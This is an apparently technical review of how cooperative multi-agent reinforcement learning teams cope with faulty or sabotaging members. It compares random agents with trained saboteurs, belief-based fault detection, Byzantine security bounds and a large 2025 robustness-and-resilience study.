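The saboteurs learned to approach the protagonists and block their paths. A random agent may wander into the same spot but seldom stays there. Suppose it stands at a position with belts on two sides, and trying to move in a direction without a belt leaves it in place. Four of its six actions then keep it there, so the probability that it blocks the position for ten more steps is (2/3)¹⁰, or about 1.7 per cent. A saboteur can stay for the whole episode. In their 2021 follow-up, Phan and colleagues calculated the best achievable result in the four-agent factory assuming that saboteurs block the entry path, so no other agent gets in.

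### Unequal numbers and weak teams

The faulty agents in the table differ in number as well as kind. Random agents replaced half of the team, while trained saboteurs replaced three quarters or more. Other results from the same experiment suggest that the number matters. QMIX teams trained without saboteurs completed more than half of their healthy agents when QMIX saboteurs filled up to half of the team, but never more than half when trained saboteurs filled three quarters or more. The saboteurs in the two tests came from different training runs, so the number may not explain the whole difference. Still, random agents might well have scored higher if they had also filled three quarters of the positions.

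The averages also include teams that had learned little. With eight agents, the DQN team trained without saboteurs completed nothing, even during training, so its flaw probability is 1 whichever replacements the tester uses. Excluding this team lowers the average for the best saboteurs from 0.71 to 0.65, and would lower an average of 0.5 for the random agents to 0.4. The Minimax and QMixMax teams also performed poorly in every test. Weak teams raise all the averages and make the replacements look more alike than they are, whereas the unequal numbers have the opposite effect.

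This happens because the flaw probability counts every healthy agent that fails to finish, whatever the reason. Suppose that 60 per cent of a team's agents finish when nothing is wrong, and 50 per cent of its healthy agents finish when half the team acts at random. The flaw probability under the fault is 0.5, but the fault accounts for only 0.1 of that. Phan and colleagues point out that flaws are easier to find with eight agents because the larger team has more conflicts and collisions and finds it harder to learn which agent earned the reward, and that this raised the random agents' score in particular. The rise above 50 per cent in the larger team is therefore weak evidence that random agents are a better test there.

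The ranking is still plausible, since a saboteur that can choose where to stand should do more damage than an agent that can't. The size of the difference is much less certain. To measure it, a tester would replace the same number of agents in the same competent team, with random agents in one set of runs and saboteurs in another, and subtract from each result the failures that occur without any fault.

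Kazari and Dán (2026), in *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, define a scale that suits this comparison. They keep the healthy agents on a fixed cooperative policy and let one agent misbehave. Its severity is

$$\eta = \frac{V_{\max} - V}{V_{\max} - V_{\min}}$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the expected return without the fault, $V$ the return with it and $V_{\min}$ the lowest return that this agent could cause. A healthy agent scores 0 and a worst-case agent scores 1.

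In the crate game where all four agents are needed, a permanently random agent leaves the team with 0.2 points and a saboteur leaves it with 0, so the random agent's severity is 0.8. In the climbing game, a random column agent reduces the payoff of the plan for the 11 cell to −6.33 points and a saboteur reduces it to −30, so the random agent's severity is 0.42. Random agents come close to the worst case when a saboteur can do little more than withhold its help, but not when it can cause damage. The factory has narrow paths, so it is probably more like the climbing game.

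The harm that trained saboteurs do also varies with the training algorithm and the team they face. With four agents and a ratio of 0.75, each episode has one protagonist and three saboteurs. In this arrangement, the QMIX and DQN protagonists still learned to finish almost every time, while the QMixMax and Minimax protagonists got much worse after about 3,000 episodes. Saboteurs that hardly hinder their own training partners can still stop other teams. The DQN saboteurs, for example, had a flaw probability above 0.6 in the tests, but a tester who judged them only by their success in training would have discarded them.

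The flaw probability also leaves out the work that the failed agents no longer do. If four of eight agents act at random and half of the healthy ones finish, the flaw probability is 0.5, but only two healthy agents of the original eight reach the exit. A team of only random agents completed nothing in the tests, so the failed agents are unlikely to make up the difference. A factory owner therefore also needs the total number of finished agents to know how much production will fall.

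### Caution in teams trained against saboteurs

In the four-agent factory, DQN teams withstood saboteurs better when they had trained with more of them. QMIX teams trained at saboteur ratios of 0.5 and 0.75 also did relatively well in tests where saboteurs made up more than half of the team.

The improvement in the eight-agent DQN teams is harder to interpret. Without saboteurs, all eight agents had to learn at once, and they never became a working team. At a saboteur ratio of 0.75, only two protagonists took part in each episode, and they learned to finish their tasks. Their completion rate stayed above 0.6 even when saboteurs made up half of the team or more. Some of this gain may have come from having fewer protagonists to coordinate, which made learning easier, rather than from practice against sabotage. The QMIX teams give a fairer comparison because they also learned the task without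 saboteurs.

Protagonists trained against saboteurs also became cautious, trying to avoid every other agent because they couldn't tell which ones would block them. In the eight-agent factory, fewer agents finished their tasks when teams trained at an antagonist ratio of 0.75 were partnered with ordinary cooperative agents. Phan writes in his dissertation that a high antagonist ratio prepares a team for many saboteurs but leads to rather poor performance when everyone cooperates. The climbing game has a similar trade-off, since preparing for the worst case lowers reward when it doesn't occur.

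Caution also makes flaws harder to find, because a saboteur has to get close to a protagonist to block it and a cautious protagonist keeps its distance. A cautious team may pass the test but take long detours when there is no saboteur, so a tester should also report its completion rate with cooperative partners.

Kazari and Dán similarly argue that worst-case training usually produces a policy that is suboptimal when all agents cooperate, and that an adversary that minimises the team reward does not represent an agent that misbehaves because it has failed. Keeping away from others should still help against a random agent, which can also get in the way. But Li and colleagues found in 2025 that robustness to one kind of disturbance does not reliably carry over to another, so a designer can't assume that a policy that withstands saboteurs will also withstand other faults.

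### Scoring the healthy agents

ARTS requires the designer to choose the antagonist ratio in advance, although nobody knows how many agents will fail. In their 2021 follow-up, Phan and colleagues removed this choice with Resilient Adversarial value Decomposition with Antagonist-Ratios (RADAR). It draws a new ratio at random every ten episodes, so the protagonists face anything from a few saboteurs to a majority. Protagonists and antagonists take turns learning, and each side's policies stay fixed while the other side's improve.

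QMIX doesn't suit groups of changing size because the neural network it uses to combine the agents' estimates is built for a fixed number of agents. RADAR adds the estimates instead, which works for a group of any size. It also multiplies the return by the share of healthy agents in the episode. Otherwise, episodes with few saboteurs would influence learning the most, because the team earns the most in them.

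RADAR's tests make a similar correction by dividing the number of agents that finish by the number of healthy agents. Suppose that 12 of 16 agents are healthy in one test and 6 of them finish, while in another test only 4 are healthy and all 4 finish. The first test scores 0.5 and the second scores 1, whereas a simple count of finished agents would rank the first higher. In these tests, an agent counts as finished once its task list is empty, even if it has not reached the exit.

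This score measures how much the failed agents interfere with the others, without counting the work the failed agents no longer do. In the factory, it separates these two effects cleanly because every agent has its own tasks. In the crate game, the healthy agents can fail simply because too few of them are left to lift the crate, so the score would still include some of the lost work.

The follow-up also used a predator-prey game, in which agents hunt prey that moves at random. To capture a prey, one predator must reach it while another is within sight. The score counts captures by healthy predators, again divided by their number, but its formula does not require the second predator to be healthy. A saboteur can therefore help with a capture just by being nearby, so a faulty predator could even be useful. This is impossible in the crate game when the faulty agent never picks the right action.

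### Separate tests for cooperation and failure

Agents can change because of an update as well as a fault, so Phan and colleagues prepared two kinds of test. In the cooperation tests, they replaced half of the team with unfamiliar but cooperative agents from another training run. In the failure tests, they replaced a quarter, half or three quarters of the team with saboteurs from other training runs. Each of these four setups had ten cases, 40 in all, and each case ran for 50 episodes at every evaluation.

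The cooperation score is the average over the ten cooperation tests. The worst-case score is the lowest result among all 40 cases, because an average could hide one disastrous result among many good ones. A low cooperation score suggests that a team depends on the habits of its own members, even if it has never faced a saboteur.

Three standard methods trained without saboteurs, including an adaptation of QMIX, had the highest cooperation scores in the four-agent factory and both predator-prey games, where RADAR was only slightly behind. RADAR had the highest cooperation score in the 16-agent factory. It also had the highest worst-case score everywhere except in the smaller predator-prey game, where the standard methods were competitive. M3DDPG, in which each agent treats all others as adversaries, had the lowest scores throughout.

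The standard methods had lower worst-case scores in the 16-agent factory than in the four-agent one. This surprised Phan and colleagues, who expected larger teams to have more resources to compensate for a failure. But agents in the factory have little opportunity to compensate because they can't take over each other's tasks, and adding twelve more mainly increases traffic.

Traffic can't be the whole explanation, though, because teams trained with RADAR had a better worst-case score with 16 agents than with four. The standard methods' lower cooperation scores with 16 agents suggest that they may also have learned the larger task less well to begin with. Both problems could be present, and the worst-case score does not separate them.

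Noise in the tests is an unlikely explanation. The lowest of many noisy results tends to fall below the true worst case, and by more when each result is less precise. When three quarters of a four-agent team are saboteurs, only one healthy agent is left, and a completion rate near one half, measured over 50 episodes, has a standard error of 7 percentage points. The 16-agent team still has four healthy agents, so its average should be at least as precise. Noise would therefore tend to lower the four-agent scores more than the 16-agent scores.

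All the failure tests used trained saboteurs rather than random agents, so the comparison between the two factory sizes is evidence about sabotage, not broken controllers. The comparison may also favour RADAR, because Phan and colleagues made the test saboteurs with versions of RADAR that had a fixed antagonist ratio. The RADAR teams had trained against similar agents, though not those particular ones.

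### What counts as a failed test

A completion rate or an average return does not tell a tester which episodes went wrong. For that, the tester can use the failure threshold of Gross and colleagues, who apply it without injecting any fault:

$$\theta = \mu - k\sigma$$

where $\mu$ is the team's mean return in normal episodes, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $k$ sets how bad an episode has to be. At their setting of $k = 2$, a team with a mean return of 12 and a standard deviation of 2 fails in every episode with a return below 8.

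Even a fault-free team sometimes falls below this line. If returns were normally distributed, it would happen in 2.3 per cent of episodes. Gross and colleagues ran 25,000 episodes in each of their environments and found rates between 0 and 5.6 per cent. Unless the tester subtracts the fault-free rate, a 5 per cent failure rate with a random agent could therefore mean a substantial effect in one team and none in another.

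To compare testing methods, Gross and colleagues use the quantile version of the threshold. They set it at the 5th percentile so that about 5 per cent of normal episodes fail in every environment. The rate is not exactly 5 per cent when many episodes have the same return, and in one of their games, ties at the threshold raised it to 8.6 per cent.

Either threshold would rate the weak DQN teams from the 2020 experiment very differently than the flaw probability does. If a team nearly always gets the same bad return, its threshold is close to that return, and a fault can hardly lower the return much further. The team would show little damage from the fault, even though its flaw probability is 1. The threshold is better for measuring the fault's effect, but testers must report the mean return with it, or a useless team could look robust.

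A threshold on the team return also counts the failed agent's missing work. Suppose four healthy agents each finish in 20 steps in the 2020 factory. Each contributes 5 points minus 2 in penalties, so the team earns 12. If one agent breaks down and finishes none of its tasks, it contributes −2 instead of 3, and the return falls to 7. With a threshold of 8, the episode counts as a failure even though the other three agents worked as well as before. This suits an owner who needs all four items, but it doesn't measure how well the healthy agents coped.

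The tester can judge the healthy agents by setting the threshold on their completion rate, but this rate varies more when there are fewer agents. Suppose each of eight agents finishes with probability 0.9, independently of the others. Then $\mu$ is 0.9, $\sigma$ is 0.106 and the threshold is 0.69. Without a fault, 4 per cent of episodes fall below the threshold. If six agents fail but do not hinder the remaining two, 19 per cent of episodes fall below it, because a single unfinished agent now lowers the completion rate to one half.

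The tester can prevent these false alarms by also scoring the normal episodes on two agents at a time. The threshold then drops to 0.48, and an episode counts as a failure only if neither agent finishes, which happens in 1 per cent of episodes without interference.

Gross and colleagues note that a low return doesn't show whether agents failed to coordinate or one of them acted badly. In one game, separately trained agents collided in 48 per cent of the failed episodes, but also in 22 per cent of the others. In a test with an injected fault, the tester knows which agent is broken but still needs a record of collisions and blocked paths to find out how that agent stopped the others.

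## Teams that must infer which member is faulty

Agents that had trained against saboteurs in the factory kept away from all their teammates. They could be less cautious if they inferred from their teammates' behaviour which ones had failed and cooperated with the rest. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) train teams to do this in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*. In a Bayesian game, players lack some information about each other and estimate it from what they observe.

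### Hidden types and beliefs

At the start of each episode, every agent $i$ receives a type $\theta_i$, which is 0 if the agent is healthy and 1 if it is faulty. The type stays the same until the episode ends, and the other agents can't see it. At each step, every agent chooses an action $a_i$ with its trained policy. The simulator then determines the action $\bar{a}_i$ that the agent carries out:

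$$\bar{a}_i = \begin{cases} a_i & \text{if } \theta_i = 0\\ \hat{a}_i \sim \hat{\pi}_i & \text{if } \theta_i = 1 \end{cases}$$

A uniformly random faulty policy $\hat{\pi}_i$ corresponds to the fault formula at $\varepsilon = 1$. Li and colleagues instead trained with a saboteur that learned to lower the team reward while the healthy agents learned to raise it.

Each healthy agent holds a belief, which is a probability for each combination of types given its history $H_i$ of observations and its own actions. In training, half of the episodes had no fault. In the other half exactly one agent was faulty, with equal probability for each. In a team of four, the belief that a particular agent is faulty therefore starts at 12.5 per cent. Bayes' rule then raises the probability of the types that make the observations likely and lowers the probability of the others:

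$$p(\theta \mid H_i) \propto p(\theta)\, p(H_i \mid \theta)$$

To apply this rule exactly, an agent would need to know the policies of all its teammates, including the faulty one. Li and colleagues therefore trained a neural network with memory to estimate the types from the history. The simulator supplies the true types during training, so each estimate can be corrected. The estimate is an extra input to the agent's policy, so the agent can act differently with a suspected teammate than with a trusted one. The method, EIR-MAPPO, builds on MAPPO, a widely used MARL algorithm.

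### Planning before and after the evidence

Let $V_\theta$ be the team's expected return from the current state when the types are $\theta$. EIR-MAPPO aims for an equilibrium in which the healthy agents' joint policy satisfies

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p(\theta \mid H)}\Big[\min_{\hat{\pi}} V_\theta\Big]$$

Every healthy agent does the best it can given its current belief about the faults, and every faulty agent does the most damage it can. Game theorists call this an *ex interim* equilibrium because the agents decide after seeing some of the evidence. In an *ex ante* equilibrium, the agents use the original probabilities $p(\theta)$ instead of the belief $p(\theta \mid H)$, so they weigh the possible faults as if they had observed nothing. Li and colleagues classify the earlier training methods of Phan and colleagues as *ex ante*.

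In the climbing game, knowing whether a partner is faulty can add 3 points per round. Suppose the column agent acts at random throughout half of all episodes and is healthy in the rest. A team that has to stick to one plan should choose the 5 cell, which averages 3.33 points per round, over the 11 cell, which averages 2.33. If the row agent knew its partner's type, the team could play for 11 with a healthy partner, and the row agent could switch to row 3 with a random one, for an average of 6.33. A team that has to infer the type loses part of this gain while it is still finding out.

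Li and colleagues prove that the *ex interim* policy eventually does at least as well as the *ex ante* policy against a worst-case agent, because the belief converges to the true type. The proof covers only the limit of infinitely many steps, so it gives no guarantee for a battle that ends before the belief has converged.

The *ex ante* formula allows agents to use their history, so an agent with memory could learn to avoid a teammate that has just misbehaved, even without an explicit belief. This complicates the experiments' main comparison, between EIR-MAPPO and a version without beliefs called EAR-MAPPO. According to the listed settings, neither version's policy network had memory, and only EIR-MAPPO's belief network could remember earlier steps. Some of EIR-MAPPO's advantage may therefore come simply from having memory.

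### The test with random teammates

Li and colleagues ran their random-agent test in three environments. They justify it briefly, writing that an agent may choose uniformly random actions, "possibly via hardware or software failure".

| Environment | Team | Task | Highest reward achievable with a saboteur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching game | 2 agents | Choose equal actions in one state and different actions in the other, for 100 rounds | 50 |
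| Level-Based Foraging | 4 agents | Collect food together on a 12 × 12 grid | 1.0 |
| StarCraft II | 4 soldiers | Defeat three enemy soldiers | 20 |

One agent was faulty throughout each test episode, and the faulty agent's position varied across episodes to cover every position in the team. With five separately trained teams per method, this gave ten combinations of team and faulty agent in the matching game and 20 in each of the others. The healthy agents' policies and the belief network stayed fixed. For the test with learned adversaries, Li and colleagues trained a new adversary against each fixed team.

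The experiments compared EIR-MAPPO with EAR-MAPPO, ordinary MAPPO, MADDPG, M3DDPG, and RMAAC, which prepares agents for errors in their observations. They also included an ideal version, True Type, whose agents are told who is faulty.

With learned saboteurs, EIR-MAPPO came close to the highest achievable reward in all three environments, well above the other methods. It did about as well as True Type, so having to infer which agent was faulty seems to have lowered the team's reward only a little. Without a fault, it performed similarly to MAPPO.

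The evidence about random teammates is less clear, because Li and colleagues discuss them together with noisy observations and with saboteurs trained against other methods. Averaged over all eleven disturbances, EIR-MAPPO beat the baselines by 5.81 per cent in the matching game, 5.88 per cent in foraging and 25.45 per cent in StarCraft. The random teammate is only one of the eleven, so the StarCraft average would be the same if EIR-MAPPO had no advantage with a random teammate and an advantage of about 28 per cent under each of the other ten disturbances.

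EIR-MAPPO and True Type had the highest rewards in almost all of the foraging and StarCraft tests. EIR-MAPPO therefore probably still ranked first among the practical methods when a random agent replaced the saboteur, but the averages do not establish this or show how the remaining methods ranked.

The matching game can't rank the methods when the partner picks one of two actions at random, because the agents' actions then match half the time whatever the healthy agent does. Every method has the same expected reward, and any difference in the results is due to chance. A saboteur makes the game a useful test of the methods, because it can exploit a healthy agent that acts predictably. The healthy agent then has to notice the sabotage and start choosing at random itself.

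The other two environments also limit the harm a random agent can do. Li and colleagues switched off collisions in foraging, so a faulty agent couldn't block anyone's path, which was the main danger in the factory. In StarCraft, the faulty soldier couldn't shoot its own side, and the three healthy soldiers still matched the enemy in number. Because a faulty agent can do little to interfere directly, the tests mostly measure whether it misleads its teammates.

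### How healthy agents reacted to a saboteur

Li and colleagues watched the StarCraft battles to see how saboteurs misled their teammates. In one battle, a saboteur moved downward and drew two MADDPG soldiers away from the fight, leaving the last one alone against three enemies. MAPPO and RMAAC soldiers showed no useful teamwork under attack.

EAR-MAPPO soldiers sometimes retreated from enemy fire at the right moment, but they split their fire between two enemies instead of finishing off one. In another battle, the saboteur advanced as if to help. Two soldiers with half their health left fell back, apparently expecting it to cover them, and the enemy killed a weaker soldier they had left exposed. With EIR-MAPPO, weak soldiers retreated while a healthy one moved forward to shield them, and the team concentrated its fire.

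These observations all concern learned saboteurs. A random soldier would rarely set such a trap, because luring others away takes several consistent moves. Choosing among five actions, it would move downward five times in a row only about once in 3,000 attempts. A random soldier can still confuse its teammates, as in the StarCraft battles of Zhao and colleagues.

### Identifying a random agent in five steps

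A random agent should be easy to identify if its teammates can see its actions and know what it ought to do. Suppose a healthy agent takes its preferred action 90 per cent of the time, while a random agent with five actions takes it 20 per cent of the time. The odds that the agent is faulty fall by a factor of 4.5 (0.9/0.2) each time a teammate sees it take the preferred action, and rise by a factor of 8 (0.8/0.1) each time it takes any other.

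Starting from a probability of 12.5 per cent, or odds of 1 to 7, the odds after five steps with $k$ preferred actions are

$$\frac{1}{7}\left(\frac{0.2}{0.9}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{0.8}{0.1}\right)^{5-k}$$

| Preferred actions in five steps | Chance if healthy | Chance if random | Belief that the agent is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 0.03% | Below 0.1% |
| 4 | 33% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 7% | 5% | 9% |
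| 2 | 0.8% | 20% | 78% |
| 1 | 0.05% | 41% | 99.2% |
| 0 | 0.001% | 33% | Above 99.9% |

Over five steps, a random agent is most likely to take the preferred action once. That result raises the observer's belief that the agent is faulty from 12.5 to 99.2 per cent. If the observer distrusts any agent that takes the preferred action two or fewer times in those steps, it catches 94 per cent of random agents and wrongly suspects 0.9 per cent of healthy ones.

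In practice the observer knows less, because a teammate's preferred action depends on what that teammate sees, which may differ from what the observer sees. If the observer predicts a healthy teammate's action correctly only half the time, one correct prediction in five raises its belief that the teammate is faulty to just 27 per cent. In the button game, each agent observed only its own position, so the observer's belief would never change.

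The EIR-MAPPO belief network may also fail to recognise a random agent that would be obvious to an observer using Bayes' rule, because the network was trained only on healthy agents and saboteurs. *Fault Tolerant Multi-agent Learning With Adversarial Budget Constraints* instead includes random faults in training and uses a learned switch to control when and where they occur.

### Why intermittent faults are harder to detect

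In the example above, an agent with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ takes the preferred action with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83, compared with 0.9 for a healthy agent. Such an agent typically takes the preferred action in four of five steps, and observing this multiplies the odds of a fault by only 1.23. The typical result for a permanently random agent multiplies them by 910. On average, the observer would need about 300 steps of the intermittent fault to collect as much evidence as five steps of the permanent one provide, but an episode in the factory lasts only 50 steps.

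Li and colleagues assume that types never change during an episode, so old evidence counts as much as new evidence. This makes a fault that begins partway through an episode slow to detect. Suppose an agent works normally for 20 steps, taking its preferred action 18 times, and then starts acting at random. It takes about 17 random steps, on average, to bring the belief back to its starting value, so a ten-step failure would end before that happened.

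An observer that gives less weight to older evidence can react faster, but it makes more false accusations. For example, if it judges each block of five steps separately and distrusts any agent that takes two or fewer preferred actions in a block, it wrongly suspects a given healthy teammate at least once in 16 per cent of 100-step episodes. Li and colleagues describe intermittent faults as a straightforward extension of their model. The formula is easy to change, but these faults are still hard to detect because they leave little evidence.

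### Beliefs trained on the wrong kind of fault

Kazari and Dán object that a belief about who is faulty doesn't help much if the team has prepared for only one kind of faulty behaviour. Their method, BATPAL, divides the severity scale from 0 to 1 into four equal levels and trains a saboteur for each. The team's belief then covers both which agent is faulty and how severe the fault is. By the earlier calculations, a permanently random agent falls in the highest level in the crate game but only the second in the climbing game.

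They tested BATPAL, EIR-MAPPO and ordinary MAPPO in a StarCraft battle with five units per team. The table gives the share of battles won.

| Faulty agent | EIR-MAPPO | MAPPO | BATPAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Severity level 1 (mildest) | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Severity level 4 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| New saboteur, maximum damage | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.72 |
| New saboteur, partly disguised | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.71 |

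At the mildest severity level, EIR-MAPPO won fewer battles than MAPPO, which had no preparation for faults. The same happened in one of the other three environments. BATPAL had an advantage at the four severity levels because it had trained against those saboteurs, but it also did better against new ones. Two methods that train against weakened or varied saboteurs, without keeping a belief about types, won 84% and 79% of battles at the mildest level, more than BATPAL. Varied training may therefore matter as much as the belief.

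EIR-MAPPO also did worse than MAPPO in a larger foraging task with no faults, where its reward was about 0.60 compared with 0.73. Li and colleagues had found no such loss in their smaller task.

Removing the belief from BATPAL reduced its win rate against the new maximum-damage saboteur from 0.72 to 0.33. Agents that received the true type instead of an estimate had a win rate of 0.34. Kazari and Dán explain that the type gives only the severity level, which doesn't determine how a new saboteur behaves. An estimate that reflects what the agents have just seen can therefore be more useful than the true type.

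The saboteurs in this comparison were all trained, so the results do not show how well BATPAL handles a uniformly random agent. They do suggest that a random agent may be conspicuous even where it does little damage, a combination rarely found in a saboteur. Kazari and Dán describe a general trade-off in which more damaging attacks also look more abnormal to teammates, but a random agent's actions are not chosen to look normal.

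### A guarantee without identifying the faulty agents

A team could also choose a plan that is safe whatever the faulty agents do, without trying to identify them. Sun and Wang (2026) study this approach mathematically in *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks*, using a model they call the Byzantine team MDP. The model has a central planner, whereas the members of the teams above each decide from their own observations.

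At each step, the planner announces a joint action for the whole team. An unknown group of agents, called the coalition, may replace its own part of the plan after seeing all of it. The planner sees the state, the reward and its own plan, but not the replacements or who made them. The same agents belong to the coalition in every episode. Sun and Wang define the security value of a policy $\pi$ as its lowest expected return over all replacement rules $q$ available to the coalition, for an episode of $H$ steps:

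$$W(\pi) = \inf_{q}\; \mathbb{E}^{\pi,q}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} R_h\right]$$

The rules for replacing actions may be random, so one possible rule is to draw each replacement uniformly. The expected return with random agents is therefore at least $W(\pi)$. The guarantee also covers an agent that repeats one action forever and, since a coalition member may keep its planned action, an agent that acts at random in a tenth of its steps.

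The guarantee is so broad that it can be of little use. In the climbing game with the column agent in the coalition, the plan for the 5 cell has the highest guaranteed score, 0 points. A planner that maximises the guarantee therefore chooses this plan even when faults are random and rare enough for the 11 cell to score more on average. The guarantee does not depend on how rare the faults are because the model does not limit the number of replacements.

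If every agent may occasionally fail, the coalition must include the whole team. In the worst case, the planner then controls nothing, and every policy has the same security value, which is the lowest return that any sequence of actions can produce. This kind of guarantee is therefore not useful for a test that gives every agent a fault probability of 0.1, however mild the fault is.

The planner also has to learn which policies are safe, and ordinary experience may not reveal this. Suppose a healthy agent chooses between two actions while its faulty partner always substitutes the same harmless action, and the team earns 1 every time. One of the healthy agent's actions would earn 0 if the partner did anything else, but the team's past rewards don't show which one. Sun and Wang prove that in such cases no learning method can reliably find the safe policy, even if it knows which agent is faulty.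 A random partner would try other actions, so the team may learn less about the danger from a stuck partner than from a random one.

Their main result limits the total shortfall in security value over $K$ episodes. Let $v^*$ be the best achievable security value, $\pi_k$ the policy in episode $k$ and $m_k$ its expected return with the faults that actually occur. Then

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(v^* - W(\pi_k)\big) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}(v^* - m_k) + \underbrace{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(m_k - W(\pi_k)\big)}_{D_K}$$

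Sun and Wang give a learning method that keeps the expected value of the first sum on the right below a bound that grows with $\sqrt{K}$, so the average per episode shrinks towards zero. The gap $D_K$ measures how much milder the actual faults are than the worst case, and it can grow in proportion to $K$. With a permanently random column agent, for example, the plan for the 5 cell earns 1.67 points per round but guarantees 0, which adds 1.67 to $D_K$ every round. The bound on the planner's shortfall therefore keeps rising even after the planner has found the safest plan. As a result, the theorem is most informative about the attackers it was designed for and provides little information about security when faults are random.

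Even without the gap, a one-round game with two agents and three actions each needs about 12 million episodes before the bound improves on the trivial limit of one point lost per episode. The planner may learn much faster than the bound implies, but the bound grows with the square root of the number of joint actions, and eight agents with five actions each already have 390,625 joint actions. The method also assumes that a difficult optimisation problem can be solved at every episode, and Sun and Wang do not show that this can be done in a reasonable time.

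Letting the coalition see the plan before acting also makes the analysis pessimistic, because a broken controller cannot exploit that information. In the matching game, a saboteur that sees its partner's choice can spoil every round, so the guarantee is 0. If the saboteur must choose blindly, the healthy agent can guarantee half of the rounds by choosing at random, which is also what the team earns with a random partner. Sun and Wang analyse the blind case separately and find that the planner may then need to randomise.

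## The 2025 study of 82,620 experiments

The tests of EIR-MAPPO and BATPAL used a few games, and most of the tests involved saboteurs. In 2025, Li and colleagues, including several of EIR-MAPPO's developers, presented a much broader comparison at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. They trained teams without faults and then tested them under 13 kinds of disturbance, two of which were random actions. They reported 82,620 experiments, which took about 230,000 hours of computing on graphics cards.

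### Tasks, algorithms and settings

The tasks come from four simulators. Pairs of robot hands stack blocks, swing a cup or throw objects to each other. Quadrotors, small aircraft with four propellers, fly in formation and avoid obstacles. Traffic agents control either the signals at 25 intersections or the speeds of cars in a convoy. In the power-grid tasks, each agent controls the inverter of a solar installation and helps keep the voltage within safe limits.

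| Environment | Tasks | Agents | Steps per episode | Random actions per episode, all agents at ε = 0.1 | Random actions per episode, one agent at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hands | 6 | 2 | About 80 | 16 | 16 |
| Quadrotors | 6 | 2 in the illustrated tasks | About 1,600 | 320 | 320 |
| Traffic | 3 | 7 to 25 | About 1,000 | 700 to 2,500 | 200 |
| Power grid | 3 | 6, 22 or 38 | About 200 | 120, 440 or 760 | 40 |

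The last two columns are calculated from the team sizes and episode lengths. They show that the two random-action tests have the same dose in a team of two but very different doses in a large team.

Li and colleagues used three algorithms: MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO. Each trains an actor, which chooses an agent's actions, using a critic, which estimates the return. MADDPG learns from stored experience, while MAPPO learns from fresh experience and limits how far each update can change a policy. HAPPO is related to MAPPO but is meant for teams whose members do different jobs.

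They also varied 15 hyperparameters, which are settings that the designer chooses before training, such as the size of the neural network. They changed one setting at a time and kept the others at their defaults, which gave 34 versions of each of the 18 tasks. With five random seeds per version, this makes 3,060 models.

Each model went through 27 evaluations, for a total of 82,620 across all models: one without a disturbance, 13 during a disturbance and 13 after it. Four of the 27 tested random actions, two during the disturbance and two after it, for a total of 12,240.

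### The two random-action tests

One test replaces actions with random ones in every agent, at ε = 0.1, and the other does so in a single agent, at ε = 0.2.

Some of the causes that Li and colleagues give for random actions, such as power fluctuations, would affect several agents at once. The test on all agents doesn't simulate this if it draws each agent's faults separately, as the formula suggests. In the crate game with four agents, of which three must choose the right action, separate faults at ε = 0.1 leave an expected reward of 0.966. If power fluctuations instead made all four agents act at random together in a tenth of the rounds, the average number of random actions would be the same, but the expected reward would be 0.903, because the spare agent would fail along with the others.

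The same two scopes apply to two kinds of worst-case action.

| Replacement action | All agents | One agent |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Greedy: the action that looks worst at this step | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Learned: the choice of an agent trained to lower the team reward | 0.1 | 0.2 in the main text, 1 in the appendix |

The two figures in the last cell affect any comparison between random and learned faults in a single agent. If the appendix is right, the saboteur controls its agent at every step, while the random fault replaces one action in five. A team could then lose more to the saboteur simply because the saboteur acts five times as often.

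The greedy attack also differs between algorithms. It uses the critic's estimates of action values where these are available, as in MADDPG. Otherwise, it picks the action the policy is least likely to take, which may not be the most damaging one.

Six of the other seven disturbances distort what agents observe through Gaussian noise, greedy errors or learned errors, again in all agents or in one. The last changes the environment, for example by making obstacles larger. For this one, Li and colleagues draw 50 variants and report the worst result, so its effect isn't directly comparable with an average over random faults.

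### Robustness and resilience as formulas

Let $G_k = \sum_{t \ge k} \gamma^t r_t$ be the discounted sum of the rewards from step $k$ onward. Robustness is the expected value of this sum over a whole episode while a disturbance $u$ is present:

$$J^{\text{robust}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,G_0 \;\big|\; \text{start in } s_0,\ u \text{ present}\,\big]$$

The average covers the normal starting states $s_0$ and the possible disturbances. For resilience, the team starts at time $t_u$ in a state $s_u$ that the disturbance has caused, and no further disturbance follows:

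$$J^{\text{resilience}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,G_{t_u} \;\big|\; \text{start in } s_u,\ \text{no further disturbance}\,\big]$$

Suppose two quadrotors hover at their goals and earn the team 1 point per step. One quadrotor's controller then sends random commands for 50 steps before working normally again. During the fault, the team averages 0.8 points per step. When the fault ends, the affected quadrotor is tilted and away from its goal.

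In team A, the aircraft returns within 20 steps, and the team earns half a point per step until then. In team B, the aircraft was never in such a position during training. It repeatedly overshoots the goal, and the team keeps earning half a point per step.

| | 50 steps with the fault | Next 100 steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| Team A | 40 | 90 | 130 |
| Team B | 40 | 50 | 90 |

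The teams are equally robust, with 40 points each, but team A is much more resilient. A tester who stopped measuring when the fault ended would see no difference between them. (The table leaves out discounting. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a literal reading of the resilience formula would multiply all rewards after step 50 by a further 0.61, but this would not change which team is ahead.)

Li and colleagues start a new episode from the disturbed state each team has reached. A team that copes well during the fault is likely to end up in a better state and so have less to recover from. Its resilience score can therefore be high partly because it is robust. Starting every team from the same set of disturbed states would separate resilience from robustness.

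Two cases with real policies show that robustness and resilience don't always occur together. In one task, two quadrotors flew to separate goals while small errors distorted their observations. They reached roughly the right places but drifted because they couldn't control their positions precisely. Once the errors stopped, they flew to their goals without difficulty, so this team was resilient but not robust.

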